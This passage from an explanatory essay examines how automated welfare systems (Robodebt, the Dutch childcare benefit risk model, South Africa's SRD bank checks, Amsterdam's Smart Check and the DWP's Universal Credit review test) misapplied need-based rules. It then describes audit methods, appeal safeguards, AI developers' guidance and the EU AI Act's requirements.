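| Use of the doctor's letter | Evidence of dependence, which matters only on the wide reading. It earns him no credit for seeking treatment. |
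| Referral | To the fund's manager, with an answer needed before the eviction date |

The narrow reading rules out help for people who are to blame, while the wide one allows illness as an excuse. Officials might add a third, that Owen's arrears were beyond his control because he had no wages to pay them with, however he lost his job. That reading would also cover people who resigned, so the manager should know about it before deciding.

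The manager may have the power to interpret the phrase or may need to ask the council. Meanwhile, the city could lend Owen enough to stop the eviction. If the council decided against him, he would have to repay the money, which would harm him much less than losing the flat while he waited.

Suppose the council decides that dependence counts as beyond a person's control if a doctor confirms it. The model should then treat Owen the same as a drinker who has refused treatment, if both have a doctor's letter. If the next applicant lost his job through gambling, the model should check with the council again, unless the council's earlier answer plainly covers gambling.

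### What the developers' guidance covers

Companies that make language models publish guidance on how the models should treat contested political questions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people with opposed views. By default, Claude should present the main views fairly, use neutral language and not volunteer its own opinion on divisive issues, but it should still state facts plainly when the evidence is clear. OpenAI's Model Spec also asks for a fair account of the significant views on disputed moral questions, with an exception for clear violations of human rights, such as slavery.

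Both documents fit the instruction to set out each reading without recommending one, and both separate disputes about values from disputes about facts. But this part of the guidance mainly covers how a model discusses an issue rather than how it decides a case. A model can describe both sides when asked whether people with addictions deserve hardship payments, but if asked to rank five applicants, it has to put one of them last. In Lukk's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the public's pattern of blame almost as closely as any other model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed it only slightly less closely, though neither had to express an opinion about blame to do so.

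Both companies let the organisation that deploys a model give it narrower instructions, within limits, so a city can add its own rules on gaps and referrals. The Model Spec tells models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking a question. Owen could lose his home if the model assumes wrongly, so it should ask. But when a model processes thousands of applications in a batch, there may be nobody in the conversation to answer, so the instructions have to name an official. Anthropic's constitution also allows Claude to refuse openly to take part in something it judges seriously wrong, but not to sabotage the work in secret.

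OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 are more specific about decisions, forbidding customers to automate high-stakes ones without human review in areas such as housing and essential government services. A city that used an OpenAI model for the hardship fund would need an official to review Owen's application even if the rules had fully determined the outcome.

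## Checking the system in use: what welfare algorithm failures show

An official who reviews Owen's application may correct a mistake in it, but will struggle to notice a mistake that the same system makes in thousands of other applications. Several governments have made mistakes on that scale, mostly with programs much simpler than a language model. The useful facts about each case are which principle the law set, what the system applied in practice, and how people discovered the difference.

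### Robodebt

The amount Australia pays unemployed people and students in benefits depends on what they earn each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government looked for past overpayments by comparing claimants' reported earnings with tax records, which often gave only a total for the year. If a claimant did not explain a mismatch, a program spread the year's earnings evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit. Officials called this income averaging, and the public called the scheme Robodebt.

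Suppose Sam earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost his job and claimed a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. He correctly reported that he earned nothing while on the benefit. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | 26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
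| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

If Sam had earned $1,000 every fortnight, the average would have been right, so the method mainly harmed people with irregular work. An annual income test isn't absurd, and some countries use one for tax credits, but the Australian parliament had promised help in the fortnights when people had too little. Averaging took that help back because they had enough at another time of year. People like Sam could clear themselves only by finding payslips, sometimes from years earlier.

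The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. It recovered over $750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023).

Claimants who appealed exposed the error early. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the lower tier of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases while the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish those decisions. The department could have appealed to the higher tier, which would have produced a public ruling, but it cancelled the individual debts and kept the method. It dropped the method only in 2019, when Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court and the government conceded that her debt was invalid.

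A Royal Commission heard from 115 witnesses, including mothers of young people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It also heard evidence that officials had ignored advice that the scheme might be unlawful. In its July 2023 report, the Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A 2020 settlement was worth $1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only $112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another $475 million.

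### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit combined need with contribution, because it went to parents who worked or studied and was larger for those on low incomes. The tax authority paid it in advance and checked claims later. From 2013 a self-learning model gave claims a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how not having Dutch nationality raised a parent's score. Dutch journalists reported that a low income, which could entitle a family to more help, could also raise the score and make officials more likely to examine the family's claim.

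Political pressure had encouraged this suspicion. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, attributes the growing pressure on Dutch authorities to find fraud partly to several incidents involving people from immigrant backgrounds. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

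A high score only led to a check. The authority ruined families by reclaiming the whole benefit when it found a fault. Suppose a couple's childcare cost €13,500 in a year, the benefit covered €12,000, and they paid only €1,000 of the remaining €1,500. A proportionate rule might reclaim about €444, the benefit on the unpaid €500 of childcare, but the authority could demand all €12,000. It also recorded many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often with little or no evidence about the individual, and then denied them an ordinary repayment plan.

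The law and the system are harder to separate here. The country's highest administrative court had long agreed that the statute required full repayment, so an agency that checked its software against the case law in 2015 would have found nothing wrong. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount.

The scandal became public through Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, and then the national ombudsman, journalists and a few persistent members of parliament. When some parents asked for their files, the authority sent them largely blacked-out pages. A parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

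### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults under 60 with "insufficient means", which the regulations define as R624 a month or less. This is a need test, with the added condition that a person may not unreasonably refuse work or education. People can apply only online. A program checks how much money reached the applicant's bank account that month and searches government records such as those for tax and unemployment insurance.

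Suppose Thandi has no income, and her sister sends her R900 to buy a school uniform for the sister's son. Because the deposit is above R624, the program treats Thandi as having enough to live on, and she loses that month's grant.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held that several of the regulations were unconstitutional. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) decided that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work or investments, which would exclude the R900. Both sides accepted that the government databases were out of date. People whom the databases wrongly listed as employed could appeal, but only using evidence from their original application.

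The government argued that a scheme this large needs safeguards against fraud and that no other method shows income as reliably. Twala agreed that safeguards were needed but found that these ones were meant to keep the number of recipients down. The government estimated that 18.3 million people fell below the income limit but budgeted for only 10.5 million. Its own grants agency had called the bank check a blunt instrument.

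The size of the harm is less certain. Between March and April 2022, the number of approved applications fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall to the new digital process, but the government cut the income limit from R595 to R350 in the same month, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed. A more useful 2021 estimate by a South African research unit suggested that old employment data could wrongly exclude 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35 per cent.

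The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. The treasury warned that the changes could cost up to R139 billion a year, Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa*, and the grants agency's lawyer said that replacing the automated process with people would cause "administrative paralysis". One judge asked why people who can't afford a phone could not get help at an office. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the organisations that brought the case put wrongful exclusions by the databases at 33 per cent and said that 99 per cent of appeals fail. That failure rate might mean that nearly all the first decisions were correct, but an appeal process that excludes new evidence would produce it even if they weren't.

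*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people receive the SRD grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid repeating the national scandal. Its Smart Check model was meant to flag applications for social assistance, the Dutch means-tested minimum income, for closer review. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025. The city had spent about half a million euros on the model, consulted outside experts and chosen a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and number of past addresses, and left out nationality, gender and age.

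The city trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. In tests, it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, even though it had no data on where anyone came from. The team changed how much each past case counted in training, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the new version on real applications for three months. This time the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, without being better at finding the ones with problems. The city ended the project that year.

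The reversal may have happened because the new applicants differed from the people in the old investigations, so a correction that worked on past cases didn't work for them. The test was expensive, but it allowed the city to find the fault before relying on the model, without anyone having to sue.

A committee that represents benefit claimants in Amsterdam had objected to the project for a different reason. Its members thought the city was treating people who asked for help as suspects, and adjusting the error rates would not have addressed that objection. The city could have used the same staff and data to find residents who qualified for help but had never applied.

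### Britain's test on Universal Credit

In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions. Testing the model is a change of policy, because a minister told parliament in December 2024 that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these reviews, as Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records.

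In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and how the results differed by protected characteristics, such as sex, race and disability. The department replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This reply is compatible with the test, because a review checks whether a payment is accurate and an official decides what happens next. But the reply gave no figures for different groups, and people selected for review have to prove their circumstances whatever the department calls the process.

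DWP checked about 25,000 claims in the first year of these reviews and has now checked more than a million. In 2024–25 it found that 20 per cent of the claims it reviewed were incorrect, against an expected 24 per cent, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*. Four out of five people reviewed were therefore already being paid correctly.

That is also the best argument for the model. To find 200,000 incorrect claims at the current rate, the department has to review a million, including 800,000 correct ones. If a model doubled the rate to 40 per cent, the department would need only 500,000 reviews, and 300,000 people with correct claims would go through one. The gain depends on the department reducing the number of reviews, and on the model not repeatedly selecting the same people for review because their lives are complicated.

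Repeated reviews can do serious harm. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes Jane, a 64-year-old from Bristol with a history of suicidal thoughts. The first review of her universal credit claim began in August 2024, and the distress it caused led her to attempt suicide. It ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, though an independent examiner later found that the DWP had given her wrong advice. The DWP started another review within three months, although it is supposed to wait six, and yet another in November 2026. She says that when she complained, a helpline worker told her, "You are getting free money; what are you moaning about?" The DWP has apologised and promised no more reviews. There is no evidence that AI selected her, but a model that selects claims without data on earlier reviews could easily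 put someone else through the same repeated reviews.

### Whether suspicion is a hidden desert test

Zajko argues that welfare surveillance continues a very old effort to separate the "deserving" from the "undeserving" poor. If that is right, an agency can bring desert into a need-based scheme without any vote, by checking some people more closely than others.

Checking a bank statement is in itself a test of entitlement. It becomes a test of desert when people who meet the rules lose money, or have to go through much more to keep it, because somebody has taken them for the wrong sort of person. The Dutch scandal fits this description, because officials gave parents worse repayment terms after labelling them as blameworthy, and nationality was a factor in whom they examined.

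Robodebt fits less well, because averaging involved no judgement of Sam's character. Somebody who had earned nothing all year could not have received a debt of this kind, so the scheme caught people who had worked, the reverse of what most supporters of a desert test would want. The suspicion was in how the government treated them afterwards. In 2016 the minister responsible warned on television that people with debts might end up in prison. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) includes a passage in which the Royal Commission contrasted two attitudes to welfare, accepting that many citizens will need income support at some time in their lives and seeing claimants as a burden on the taxpayer. The commission thought Robodebt exemplified the second.

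In South Africa, the judge found that the motive was to save money. The obstacles favoured people who had a smartphone and a bank account they didn't share, and having these has little to do with need or desert. So the theory explains the Dutch case and part of Robodebt, but not welfare algorithms in general.

Software can also change the idea of who deserves help without anyone suspecting it. In LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi draw this conclusion from Peru's system for classifying poor households. Once officials rely on the system's classifications, they can come to define poverty by them.

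### Why need-based schemes still have to prevent fraud

Supporters of checks can reply that fraud takes money from the people a scheme is for. If a hardship fund holds £80,000 and pays £8,000 to people who invented their debts, ten tenants with real debts of £800 each get nothing. Honest mistakes matter too, since overpaid claimants can end up in debt, as DWP points out. The department estimates that its reviews saved £581 million between 2022 and 2025, and puts benefit fraud at 2.2 per cent, down from a peak of 3.0 per cent in 2021–22.

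Fraud may also weaken public support for helping people in need. Aarøe and Petersen's experiment showed that people quickly turn against a claimant who seems unwilling to work, and they are unlikely to be kinder to one who lies. A city that never checked claims might soon lose its hardship fund.

This is a strong argument for accurate checks. It doesn't justify Robodebt, which created false debts and left taxpayers to pay the compensation, or politicians exaggerating fraud. The Royal Commission heard that welfare fraud in Australia was tiny, and observed that ministers' statements had given a different impression. Such statements can damage public trust by themselves.

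AI also does not necessarily find much fraud. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the DWP's earlier model, which checks requests for Universal Credit advance payments, directly saved less than £5 million in three years. It did so by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected, which is a saving of at most about £714 per request, before the cost of running the model.

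### Changing one fact at a time

An agency can test for a hidden desert rule by changing only the cause of an applicant's hardship. It could take 200 anonymised files and write two versions of each, one in which the applicant lost a job because the firm closed and one in which they lost it because of drinking. The income, debts, medical outlook and documents stay the same. If the cause doesn't matter under the rules, the system should make the same decision, pay the same amount and be equally likely to flag either version for investigation.

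A language model may give different answers to identical files, so the agency also needs to run 200 unchanged files twice. If the decision changes in 8 of those pairs and in 22 of the pairs with different causes, the cause probably explains most of the extra 14, because chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The agency should then check whether the drinkers did worse in most of the 22.

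Robodebt would have passed this test because its calculations did not depend on why people were out of work. The agency therefore has to use the law to choose which facts to change, only some of which should affect the result.

| System | Change only | Result the law requires | Result the system gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | When in the year a person earned the money | A different benefit | The same benefit |
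| Dutch risk model | The parent's nationality | The same treatment | A different risk score |
| South African bank check | Whether R900 is a monthly wage or money for someone else | Refusal for the wage only, on the High Court's reading | Refusal for both |

Each of these tests would have taken an afternoon and a few invented files. Such tests are weaker at finding indirect bias. Amsterdam's model didn't use nationality, so changing it in a test file would have made no difference, and the city found the problem only by comparing results for real groups of people.

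### Counting both kinds of mistake

A single accuracy figure conceals who bears the mistakes. Suppose two systems each decide 10,000 claims, of which 8,000 come from eligible people.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused | 400 | 100 |
| Ineligible people paid | 100 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Share of eligible people refused | 5% | 1.25% |
| Share of ineligible people paid | 5% | 20% |

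System A makes 7,700 payments and System B makes 8,300, so a department that measures success by savings will prefer A. But A leaves four times as many people without help that the law promised them, so it does worse if the purpose of the benefit is to meet need. The people who set the rules should also decide how many wrongful payments are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful refusal.

Agencies usually know much more about wrongful payments than about wrongful refusals, because they look for the payments. People who are wrongly refused often give up and disappear from the records. An agency can estimate how many there are by drawing a random sample of refusals each month, contacting the applicants and having experienced officials decide the cases again. It should publish both error rates for groups such as disabled people and carers. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains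 that British reviews can uncover underpayments as well as overpayments. A single figure for "incorrect" claims therefore doesn't show whether claimants were paid too much or too little.

### Checking the officials who check the system

Governments often answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. To find out whether that person is really deciding, the agency has to look at overrides, cases where an official departs from the system's suggestion. If officials override 1 per cent of suggestions, the system may be excellent, or officials may be accepting its suggestions without checking them. The 7,000 advance requests that DWP staff rejected aren't enough to tell which is true of the British model, because that figure leaves out the flagged requests that staff approved.

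A better method is to give a sample of cases to a second official who can't see the system's suggestion. If the two officials often disagree, the first may be deferring to the system. The agency can also plant files with known mistakes, such as a loan recorded as a wage, and count how many the officials catch. The sample should include overrides as well as approvals, because an official might repeatedly override the system to one group's disadvantage.

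When a system flags claims for investigation, the agency should also investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. If it checks only flagged claims, it will find errors only among them, and the next version of the model will learn to associate errors with those claimants.

### Reasons and appeals

A claimant can challenge a decision only if she knows which fact it rests on. Thandi could not answer a message that she had "sufficient means", but she could answer one that read: "We counted R900 that reached your account on 3 March as income. If it was a loan or belonged to someone else, tell us by 30 March." A useful reason includes the fact, its source and the rule that makes it relevant.

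The head of the DWP told MPs that publishing too much about its models could help fraudsters, The Stack reports. That may justify keeping some details of a risk model secret, but Thandi needs to know only about her own R900. In Britain, claimants learn when an automated decision has affected their case and how to ask for a person to review it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025). But if a model picks the claims and staff make every decision, the department may not count the selection as an automated decision, and the claimant might never hear about the model.

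The appeal must also be able to correct the mistake. The South African High Court ordered the government to let applicants present new evidence, according to the law firm Fasken (2025). In Britain, JUSTICE and AJC's *Reforming Benefits Decision Making* (2024) recommends giving proper weight to claimants' own accounts, which matters most for people whose circumstances no database records. The agency should also look for patterns in the appeals it loses. Australia's tribunal repeatedly found the flaw in Robodebt, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. If three claimants win on the same point, the agency should suspend the rule for everyone until it can answer the objection.

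During an appeal, the agency should normally keep paying and stop collecting the debt. If Sam loses, the government can recover the $5,850 a few months late, but if it takes the money before he wins, he may have missed his rent by then. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), when it required a hearing before officials cut off a person's welfare payments. Some people will appeal just to delay repayment, and the agency will never recover part of that money. It can limit the loss by deciding appeals quickly and by making an exception where it has strong evidence of fraud. Big Issue reported in January 2024 that the DWP used to suspend payments automatically when its model flagged a claim, but dropped this practice after complaints from claimants and politicians.

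### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act, which also bans social scoring, will make several of these checks compulsory in the European Union. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. AI that triages emergency patients is also high-risk.

The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the Act as passed in 2024, systems that public authorities were already using had until August 2030 to comply, unless their developers changed the design significantly.

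Developers will have to manage risks, check their training data for bias, test accuracy, keep technical records and design the system so people can oversee it. A benefit office will have to assign trained staff with the authority to overrule the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them. Before first using the system, the office must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision can ask the office to explain what part the AI played and the main reasons for the result. The Act does not require the office to pause recovery during an appeal, so that still depends on national law.

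A model that only selects claims for review is harder to classify, because its developer could argue that it doesn't evaluate eligibility. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but the exemption doesn't cover profiling, and scoring claimants by risk is profiling. The Dutch childcare model, which learned from data and led to the recovery of benefits, would probably have been high-risk. The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt even if Australia had been in the EU, because dividing a year's income by 26 is a rule that people wrote, like Germany's pension formula.
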